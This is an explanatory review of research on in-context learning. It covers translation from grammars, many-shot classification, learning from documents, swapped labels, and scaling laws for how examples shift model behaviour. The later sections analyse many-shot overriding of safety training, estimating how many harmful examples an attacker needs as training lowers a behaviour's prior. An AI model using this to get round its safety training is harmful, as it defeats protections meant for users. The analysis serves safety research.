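
Petty and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5 and three small Gemma 3 models, with grammars of 25 to almost 10,000 rules and sentences of 3 to 50 words. A translation had to match the reference translation exactly to count as correct. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Their accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly the size a human language would need. Accuracy fell less steeply with sentence length, but dropped noticeably beyond 20 words.

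Models get fewer long sentences entirely right partly because there are more words to get wrong, so the score can fall even if the model applies the rules equally well at every length. A model that gets each word right 95% of the time will get about 86% of three-word sentences entirely right, but only 36% of 20-word sentences.

The effect of grammar size is harder to dismiss, but it may come mainly from the longer word lists the model had to search, and less from complicated syntax. Most rules in a large grammar only pair a word with its translation, as rules 3 to 5 do above. GPT-5's most common errors also concerned words. It chose the wrong word from the target language, left a word untranslated, or omitted one.

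The experiments on word order support this. The source language always put the subject first, then the verb, then the object, as English does. GPT-5 performed almost the same whether the target language used that order, put the verb last, or put the object first and the subject last. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages have object-verb-subject as their basic order, so GPT-5 must have been following the rules in the prompt rather than relying on the most familiar pattern.

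Verb agreement did make translation harder. GPT-5 did best when neither language's verbs changed to agree with their subjects, and worst when only the target language's verbs did. The extra verb forms may have given the model more entries to search and more words to spell correctly. Wrong endings do not explain the result, because Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the right verb.

Script mattered more. GPT-5 translated best into languages written in Latin letters, worse into those in Cyrillic and worse still into those in Hebrew. When the Hebrew spelling included vowel marks, it got no sentence right at any sentence length or grammar size. The rules were equally clear in every script, so a model may extract the right answer from the grammar and still fail to write it. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models tend to produce character sequences that resemble their training text.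 With unfamiliar scripts, GPT-5 also invented words and mixed in letters from other alphabets.

Petty and colleagues also compared exact matching with the usual scores based on overlap. In every experiment, chrF++ and BLEU, a similar score, made the translations look considerably more accurate than they were. A 20-word translation with one wrong word gets no credit under exact matching but still overlaps heavily with the reference. Exact matching is arguably too harsh, since such a translation would be decent for many purposes, but a high overlap score can also hide a serious mistake, as it did with the dog and the fish.

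These results show that a current model can translate from rules alone. Aycock and colleagues had found no evidence of this in their experiments on natural languages. But the invented languages are far simpler than natural ones and lack, for example, prepositional phrases, so the results don't show that the model could do the same with a book like Visser's. Petty and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on one part of the task. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may manage larger grammars.

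### Training a model to use what is in its prompt

A developer can try to train a model to make better use of a grammar or a dictionary. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The training data came from four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages with few speakers. Each prompt contained two dictionary entries for every word in the sentence to be translated, three or five similar sentences with translations, and, where available, two passages from a grammar.

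During training, the model wrote several translations of each sentence, and a program gave each a reward *r* equal to its chrF score on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then compared each reward with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose four translations get rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.07, so A is −1.4 for the worst translation, 0 for the two in the middle and +1.4 for the best. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each translation according to A. The reward depended only on the final translation, and there were no restrictions on how the model reasoned beforehand.

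For comparison, the team trained the same models on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning on the reference translations. These are Qwen3-4B's chrF scores with the full material in the prompt:

| Training | Romansh varieties in the training data | Other Romansh varieties | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

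Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning on the languages in the training data and their close relatives, but reinforcement learning worked better on all five unseen languages (Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin). These five were absent from this training, though Qwen's pre-training data may well have included some Wolof or Guarani. Šnajdr and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning stores knowledge of particular languages in the weights, whereas reinforcement learning teaches a general skill of using reference material.

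The supervised model may also have failed on the unseen languages because the long prompts often led it to write something that was not a translation into the target language. It scored 0.29 on Kalamang, better than the untrained model's 0.26, but only between 0.01 and 0.06 on the other four languages. A wrong but fluent sentence in the right alphabet would normally score higher than that. On Kachin, the model scored 0.18 with no material in the prompt and 0.01 with it.

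The reinforcement-learning model also had the advantage of being trained on chrF, the same metric used to test it, so it could have learned tricks that raise the score without improving the translation. But when the team removed the reference material, its average on the five languages was slightly below the untrained model's, so the gain seems to come from using the material. For example, the model translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with the material and as "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without it.

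The scores are still low. The model reached 0.35 when translating into Kalamang, or 35 on the usual scale, while all the larger models that MiniMax tested with half the grammar book scored above 48.

Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the prompt missing. Without the grammar passages, the score for translating into Kalamang fell by only 1.5 points on the usual scale. It fell by 7.3 without the parallel sentences and by 8.4 without the dictionary. Even after training that rewarded any successful use of the prompt, the model got little from the grammar. This agrees with what Aycock and colleagues found using different models and a different method.

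A model may get more from grammar rules if the prompt shows where each one applies. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for translation into English from Xibe, spoken in north-western China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. It used sentences in which linguists had already marked each word's role and the word it depends on. One prompt contained the dictionary entries and a plain list of the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. Another arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis that built up the sentence from its smallest phrases, with blanks for the model to fill in the meanings.

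The analysis helped five of the six models in both languages, and results for the smallest model were mixed. Qwen3-8B's chrF score rose from 20.8 to 31.2 for Chintang and from 26.7 to 27.8 for Xibe. However, the prompt with the analysis included the linguists' parse of the sentence being translated as well as grammar rules. Someone translating a new text would rarely have such a parse.

Pei and colleagues then tried to train models to write such analyses themselves. Qwen3-8B scored 25.1 for Chintang after fine-tuning on completed analyses and 25.5 after further reinforcement learning, well below the 31.2 it scored with the linguists' analysis in its prompt. The trained models copied the format well, but they often misread the structure of a sentence or chose the wrong sense of a word.

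Reinforcement learning helped much less here than in the experiment by Šnajdr and colleagues. Pei and colleagues suspect that they sampled too few answers per prompt, only four or eight, for the models to discover correct analyses. They also started with models that had learned to write flawed analyses, which may have been harder to correct.

### Is this learning a language?

There is a good case for calling this learning. GPT-4o-mini formed plurals of words it had never seen from a rule it had just read, and GPT-5 put sentences into an order that hardly any human language uses. Neither could have copied the answers from examples. We would still say that a person in the first weeks of a language course is learning, even though they also work slowly, with a dictionary and a table of endings, and make more mistakes as the sentences get longer.

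But a student gradually needs the books less, while a model loses most of its ability to translate Kalamang when the dictionary and sentences are removed. With real languages, the models also got most of their benefit from looking up words and imitating similar sentences, which a person could do for an afternoon without learning much. All of these tests used single sentences, so they didn't measure whether a model could follow a story or hold a conversation in the new language.

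For Kalamang, "translating with reference material" is therefore the more accurate description so far. The models do learn in context, but they mostly learn vocabulary and patterns, plus a few simple rules when someone has picked out the right ones for them. For machine translation of a small language, Aycock and colleagues recommend collecting more translated sentences rather than writing more grammatical description.

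That advice is based on translation tests that Aycock and colleagues ran on models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's success with small formal grammars suggests that newer models might get more out of Visser's explanations. Aycock and colleagues have published the two halves of the book, so testing this would not take much work.

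## How well do models learn other tasks from hundreds or thousands of examples?

Researchers have also used long prompts to teach models to sort customers' messages, recognise an author's style and apply the laws of an invented country. Most of these tasks have a single right answer, which makes them easier to score than Kalamang translation.

### From ten examples to a thousand

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published the first systematic study of many-shot learning in 2024, according to *AdapShot* (2026), a later paper on making such prompts more efficient. They gave Gemini 1.5 hundreds of examples instead of a handful, and its results improved substantially on both classification and free-text tasks. Because writing hundreds of answers by hand is expensive, they also tried using solutions that a model had written, and prompts that contained only the questions. Questions alone can't teach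 a model how to solve a problem, so they can help only by bringing out something it can already do. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that Agarwal's team sometimes got the best result with fewer examples than the maximum.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured the gains on open models with about seven billion weights. Most of their tasks involved sorting short texts into categories. In Banking-77, for instance, the model reads a bank customer's message and picks one of 77 labels, such as "lost or stolen card". The examples came at random from the training data, and the software let the model output only valid labels. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, that each model reached with any number of examples:

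| Task | Labels | Llama 2, 4,000-token window | Llama 2, 80,000-token window | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 83.4 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 93.2 |

Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window by an average of 36.8 points. The longer window helped most on the two tasks with the most labels, as expected, since ten examples can illustrate at most ten of Clinic-150's 151 labels. The long-window version had also had extra training on long texts, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference. Filling the window with random examples did little harm, leaving accuracy no more than 2.3 points below its best.

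Stronger models levelled off sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, this time without restricting the output to valid labels. Accuracy rose at first and then flattened fairly early, while the number of invented labels kept falling. So part of the gain came from learning what the labels were called. A strong model can already identify what a customer wants, so once it has learned the labels, further examples add little.

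### Looking up similar examples or learning the task

A model given a thousand labeled examples could use all of them to work out where one category ends and the next begins. It could instead find the few examples most like the new message and copy their label.

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether a model needs to build up an overall picture of the task as it reads the examples, or mainly looks up similar examples at the end. As a model processes each token, it draws information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. Normally, it processes the 900th example in light of the previous 899. The team divided the examples into blocks and cut most of these links. An example could draw only on its own block, the two blocks before it and the very first block, while the final question could still draw on every example. The cuts should have sharply reduced accuracy if the model needed the overall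 picture, but made little difference if it mainly looked up similar examples.

Links between examples in different blocks made little difference. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy the model had with all its links, and results on the other tasks were similar. With the block size fixed at about ten or more, adding blocks still raised accuracy dramatically, although each example was linked to no more examples than before. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy was close to zero. The model evidently needs some nearby examples to interpret each one, but not hundreds.

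The cuts were less severe than the block size suggests, because with blocks of 50 an example could still draw on up to 199 others. When answering the final question, the model could also combine weak evidence from many examples, which isn't quite the same as copying from the nearest few. But another of the team's results suggests that the model looks up similar examples. When a program chose the examples that shared the most distinctive words with the new message, one chosen example beat one random example by 51.5 points on Banking-77. With 1,500 examples in the prompt, the advantage shrank to 4.9 points, presumably because a random set of that size usually contains something similar. This resembles the Kalamang result in which five similar sentences per word worked better than the whole book.

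These results partly reflect the choice of tasks. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) found that most of the classification tasks then in common use tested whether a model could learn from similar examples. It proposed a set of tests that also includes tasks for which a model has to consider all the examples. According to *AdapShot*, models handled 64,000 tokens on the tasks that test learning from similar examples, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 on the tasks that require all of them.

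*MIR-Bench* (2025) tests models on problems where lookup should help much less. It turns existing programming exercises into 6,930 problems in which the model sees up to 2,048 input-output pairs and has to work out the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Scores varied greatly between models, and none came close to solving every problem.

Models can do more than recall tasks from training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, asked models to identify who had written each of a set of private messages between two of them. No model could have learned their writing habits beforehand, yet all but one did better than chance, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. A model might do this by comparing a new message with similar earlier ones, but it can only have got that information from the prompt.

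### The same data in a prompt and in fine-tuning

A developer with a thousand examples could also fine-tune the model on them. Bertsch and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting using Llama 2. With a fairly small set of examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights. On most tasks, LoRA did not match prompting even with more examples. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than the context window could hold gave the best results on most tasks. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples, probably because 151 categories take a lot of data to learn.

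Whether prompting or fine-tuning takes less compute depends mostly on how often the model will be used. Storing the processed prompt reduces the compute needed for each answer, but the model still has to attend to all the examples each time. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to a prompt with 1,000 if compute per answer matters most. Storage also works only if the examples stay the same, so choosing new ones for every question takes a lot of compute. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that combines a large stored set of random examples with a few chosen for each question.

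All of these comparisons used test questions of the same kind as the examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, instead tested whether a model could draw conclusions from what it had learned. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities, with statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The model had to name the director of that film from a list of four people. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right almost every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on the same data. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce in answer to other descriptions, regardless of the question.

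Prompting also did better on other data, though by a smaller margin. In one test, the model learned a hundred comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and had to choose the correct reversal. Prompting was also clearly better on syllogisms, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

The largest dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. Prompting was still better overall, even though each prompt for the largest datasets included only about an eighth of the articles. The team left the rest out because the model did worse with longer prompts, but the articles repeated many facts, so this lost less information than it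 might seem. Neither method did well when the model was given only one fact about a category.

Fine-tuning can make up much of the difference if the training data states the conclusions explicitly. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than prompting. This takes more computing time during training, but the developer only has to do it once.

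So prompting tends to work better than fine-tuning when there are few examples or when the model has to reason from the material in a new direction. Fine-tuning tends to work better when there is a lot of data and the questions resemble it. Combining the two can work better than either alone, as the experiments with swapped labels below illustrate.

### Learning rules and procedures from documents

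Besides learning from examples, a model with a long context window could in principle learn tasks from manuals, regulations and records, as employees do. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) contains 1,899 tasks of this kind, based on 500 sets of documents. Specialists invented the material, altered real material, or chose subjects too new or obscure for a model to know well. One set contains the laws and past cases of a fictional country, which the model must use to decide new cases. Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

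These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved with the documents:

| Model | All tasks | Applying rules | Following procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
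| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 9.0 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

The scores are very low partly because the marking is strict. Tasks have an average of 16.6 criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would solve only 24% of the tasks. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but it failed the task because its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace. A customer would probably also consider this a failure, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing from the manual.

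Every model did worst when it had to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulation, and better when the documents stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. Higher reasoning effort raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1.

Models most often failed by ignoring something in the documents or misapplying it. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something and 62% misapplied something, and many did both. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, but it agreed with two other judge models more than 90% of the time. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) found similar problems on 102 tasks whose material includes images.

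In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, find patterns that can be found only by combining many observations. A prompt might contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of one chess player's games and ask for the player's next move in a new position. Another might contain a long series of rock-paper-scissors games and ask how likely a player is to make each move. More observations should make such tasks easier.

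The strongest models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact in a prompt of 512,000 tokens, but on the pattern tasks many barely beat simple strategies such as guessing. Some models improved on these tasks as the prompt grew to a moderate length, then got worse. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning shows how this can happen. It had to predict a market movement from a list of numbers, found two examples where the answer matched the last number in the list, and applied that rule without checking the other examples.

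Some of these tasks may be close to impossible for anyone. Two of the six require predicting market movements, which professional traders also struggle to do, so a score near chance on those two is weak evidence of how well a model learns. The chess and rock-paper-scissors results are better evidence. Yen and colleagues tested the strongest models on only 50 questions per task, and no GPT-6 model was among them.

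Yen and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models often did worse than the base models they were made from, by up to one standard deviation for two models trained to reason at length. These models sometimes reached their output limit before answering, but doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't help. Current methods for improving models at mathematics and programming may be weakening their ability to learn patterns from a long prompt, though no one has yet shown which part of the training is responsible.

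### How much of a long prompt do models use?

Part of the difficulty comes from length alone. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points and fell behind much smaller models, while one model lost nothing. Many of the extra errors were made-up answers to questions about things the documents never mentioned.

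*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on a wider range of tasks and lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models lost a roughly constant number of points each time the length doubled, up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, the models' scores diverged sharply, and some dropped suddenly. Models that reason before answering scored higher at every length.

A model can also do well on a long prompt until the question gets harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, mostly on prompts of 128,000 tokens. The models did well on the basic versions of several tasks, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder, even though the prompts were no longer. How much of its context window a model can use therefore depends on the task. A model may be able to find one clause in a million-token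 contract but fail to work out a pattern that depends on the whole text.

### When the examples contradict what the model knows

In all of these tasks, the prompt adds to what the model knows or leaves it unchanged. Safety training is different, because examples of unwanted behavior contradict what the model has already learned. Researchers had studied this kind of conflict on harmless tasks well before context windows became long.

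*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested models on six tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt had 32 examples, and in some prompts all the labels were flipped, so praise was labelled "negative" and complaints "positive". The team still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, one that guessed would get 50%, and one that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%.

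The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped labels, so the model followed the examples more than three-quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The largest original GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", large models did almost as well as with ordinary labels, but small ones lost much more accuracy. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can set aside what a word means and follow the examples.

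Later work supports the trend but not such a firm boundary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how strongly four models favoured the swapped label over the true one. The margin is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which converts directly into odds:

| Weights in the model | Margin | Odds in favour of the swapped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.03 | 0.97 to 1 |
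| 1.7 billion | +0.14 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 billion | +0.35 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 billion | +1.05 | 2.9 to 1 |

In the smallest model, the meaning of the words and the pattern in the examples had almost equal influence. In the largest, the words had only 73% as much influence as the examples. So an 8-billion-weight model did something that GPT-3 could not do with more than 20 times as many weights, though the tests were not identical.

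Even smaller models can follow swapped labels on some tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with just over a billion weights learned them in tasks such as recognising hate speech, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot truly reverse the meaning of a label. Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure the effect. Kossen and colleagues looked at probabilities as well as answers, and report that their results contradict the claim that small models ignore swapped labels. The probability of the swapped label can rise a lot before the model's answer changes, just as an unwanted answer can become more likely before anyone sees it.

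Kossen and colleagues also found that their models learned swapped labels well enough to beat guessing, but stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and that adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were swapped helped at first, but not in the end. They concluded that a prompt cannot fully overcome what a model learned in pre-training. This may be too strong for current models, because the largest context window in their main family of models held only about 4,000 tokens, so they could not test a thousand examples.

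The number of examples needed to make a model switch varies. Thirty-two were enough to make text-davinci-002 switch most of the time. In a later experiment on financial news (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025), a model needed substantially more examples to swap its labels than to take on a persona. A model can probably imitate a kind of character from its training data more easily than it can use a common word to mean its opposite.

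Fine-tuning overcomes such habits more easily than prompting does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a set of reasoning tasks. Prompting alone did poorly, fine-tuning did significantly better, and fine-tuning the model on prompts that themselves contained examples did best.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to follow examples that contradict what it has already learned. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. With all the labels swapped, accuracy fell as low as 31% for the original models but never clearly below 50% for the fine-tuned ones, so the fine-tuned models resisted the examples better. They also did better than the originals when the labels were "foo" and "bar", so they weren't worse at learning from examples in general. But text-davinci-002,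 which readily followed swapped labels, belonged to a family that OpenAI had also fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this kind of training doesn't reliably stop a few dozen contrary examples from overriding what a model has learned.

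## Why does the effect of examples grow so regularly with their number?

The experiments with swapped labels mostly tested whether a model would follow contrary examples, not how much each further example adds. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2024 with prompts of up to a few hundred examples. They found that one short formula described the results for both harmless tasks and unwanted behaviour. If the formula holds, researchers can use short prompts to estimate the effect of much longer ones. How far they can trust these estimates depends on why the formula works, which researchers still dispute.

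### The power law

The formula gives the average NLL of the answer that the examples point to:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the intercept, which is the NLL after one example when K is 0. The exponent α is the slope, and a larger α means that further examples make the answer more likely at a faster rate. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never crosses, however many examples the prompt contains. With K = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

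ln NLL = ln C − α ln n

so the results lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Suppose an unwanted answer has a probability of 0.001 after one example, so that C is 6.9, and suppose α is 0.5 and K is 0. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the NLL:

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
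| 64 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls by the same factor at every step, but the probability of an unwanted answer stays low for the first few examples and then climbs quickly. The change would therefore look sudden to a tester who only counted unwanted answers.

To find how many examples bring the NLL down to a target t, one solves the formula for n:

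n = (C/t)^(1/α)

A probability of one half corresponds to an NLL of 0.69, which is a tenth of C, so reaching it takes 10², or 100, examples. If α were 0.25, it would take 10⁴, or 10,000. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25.

The floor K can matter just as much. If K isn't 0, t − K replaces t in the formula. With K = 0.35, the number of examples needed rises from 100 to about 400, and with K above 0.69 no number is enough. K is hard to estimate from short prompts, because the other term makes up most of the NLL when n is small. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore unreliable even if the formula is right.

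Anthropic's researchers fitted the power law to harmful answers, insults and replies to questionnaires about bad character traits. To test whether the pattern was specific to such behaviour, they also ran six harmless sets of questions on the pre-trained model behind Claude 2.0, covering logic, trivia, common sense, popular misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns and the truth of everyday claims. The NLL again followed a power law, which the team took as some evidence that the override relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. The result also agrees with Xiong and colleagues (2023), who found that the NLL of ordinary text falls as a power law in the number of tokens before it.

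The formula has limits at the low end. The models that the team compared settled into a straight line only once the prompt had enough examples. With no examples at all, n^(−α) is infinite, whereas a real model gives the answer some finite NLL. The team therefore also tried a bounded power law:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The curve equals C + K at n = 0 and approaches an ordinary power law once n is well above n_c. It fitted small numbers of examples better, though the researchers acknowledge that this could just be because it has an extra number to adjust.

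The slope for in-context learning also seems to vary with the model and the task. On a set of school mathematics problems and a set of questions about misconceptions, one slope fit the results for models of several sizes, up to 52 billion weights. A single slope didn't fit the results for a questionnaire about psychopathy, and in the Claude 2.0 family the larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure the slope for each model and task, and an explanation of the power law has to account for the differences.

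### The Bayesian law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the curve from the assumption that a model weighs several possible behaviours and shifts weight towards those that best explain the examples. The simplest case has two behaviours, the one shown in the prompt (+) and the model's usual behaviour (−). Their weights before the first example, called priors, are ρ₊ and ρ₋, which add up to 1. The behaviour shown in the prompt would produce each example with probability P₊, and the usual behaviour with a lower probability, P₋.

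Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the probability that its behaviour would have produced all n examples. The odds in favour of the behaviour shown are then

odds = (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)ⁿ

so every example multiplies the odds by the same factor. In practice, an example has many tokens and may carry more or less evidence than one such step. Arora and colleagues therefore replace n with kn, where k is an efficiency term that they estimate from the data. If k is 0.5, two examples count as one. The probability of the next answer of the same kind is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the updated odds:

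p = (ρ₊·P₊^(kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(kn+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(kn))

The derivation treats all the examples as identical, which real ones are not, so the formula can at best describe average behaviour.

Suppose the examples are answers to yes-or-no questions. One character would give the answers shown 80% of the time, and the model's usual character would give them 40% of the time. With k = 1, each example doubles the odds. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the numbers are as follows:

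| Examples | Odds for the character shown | Probability of the next such answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 to 31 | 0.41 |
| 10 | about even | 0.60 |
| 15 | 33 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 20 | about 1,000 to 1 | 0.80 |

If each example doubles the odds, ten examples multiply them by 1,024, which brings prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to about even. The probability of the answer hardly changes over the first five examples, rises steeply over the next ten, and then levels off at 0.80, the probability that the character itself would give that answer. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, reaching even odds takes about 20 examples.

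### How much protection does a lower starting point give?

The power law and the Bayesian law give very different answers when a developer makes a behaviour less likely at the outset. Suppose training lowers the initial probability of an unwanted answer from 0.001 to 0.000001, which doubles its NLL from 6.9 to 13.8. The table shows how many examples it would then take to bring the answer to a probability of one half, or in the Bayesian case to bring the odds to even:

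| Law | Starting at 0.001 | Starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| Power law, α = 0.25 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Bayesian law, odds double each time | 10 | 20 |

The comparison is rough, because the prior is the weight of a whole behaviour, while the intercept is the NLL of particular answers. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Under the Bayesian law, each thousandfold cut in the prior adds ten examples, so another cut would bring the total to 30. Under the power law, each cut raises the intercept, which multiplies the number of examples, so another cut would raise the total from 400 to 900 with α = 0.5.

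Safety training seems to work mainly by raising the intercept or, in Bayesian terms, lowering the prior. How much protection this gives depends on which law is closer to the truth. If the Bayesian law is right, an attacker needs only a few more examples, and the context window can hold thousands. Under the power law, the training could raise the number needed beyond what fits in the window, at least until windows grow.

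Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose something in between in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They keep the Bayesian formula for the odds, written with logarithms:

ln(odds) = ln(prior odds) + evidence

However, they let the evidence grow as n^(1−α), more slowly than the number of examples. With α = 0.5, a hundred examples count for only ten times as much as one. If the first example doubles the odds, 100 examples now bring odds of 1 to 1,000 to about even, and 400 do the same for odds of 1 to 1,000,000. The power law with a slope of 0.5 gives the same numbers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the hundredth example counts as much as the first.

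Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five questionnaires about character traits and up to 128 examples. They also changed the model's starting tendency, or prior, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity (activation steering). This shifted the whole curve, so that the model switched after fewer or more examples, as expected if the prior and the evidence simply add up. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This is impressive, but the predictions were for steering strengths left out when fitting the formula, not for longer prompts, so we can't judge from them how well the formula would predict the effect of a thousand examples.

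It is also unclear why later examples count for less. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) derives the same discount, but for training steps rather than examples in a prompt, and it assumes that training follows a power law. A simpler explanation may be that examples overlap. After fifty answers from the same character, another one probably adds little new information.

### What a good fit can show

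Arora and colleagues compared the formulas on small models that they had trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five random sources, each with its own hidden rules for producing symbols. The team then gave the models examples from one source and recorded the probability of the correct next symbol. Besides the two power laws and the Bayesian law, they tried a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. The table shows each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, first when fitted to the whole curve, and then when fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest:

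| Formula | Whole curve | Predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

The logistic formula fitted the whole curve best, but all four formulas were so close that the differences hardly matter. The Bayesian law was clearly the best at prediction. It also did best on a second set of models with a different training schedule, where its error was 0.047, compared with 0.073 for the power law.

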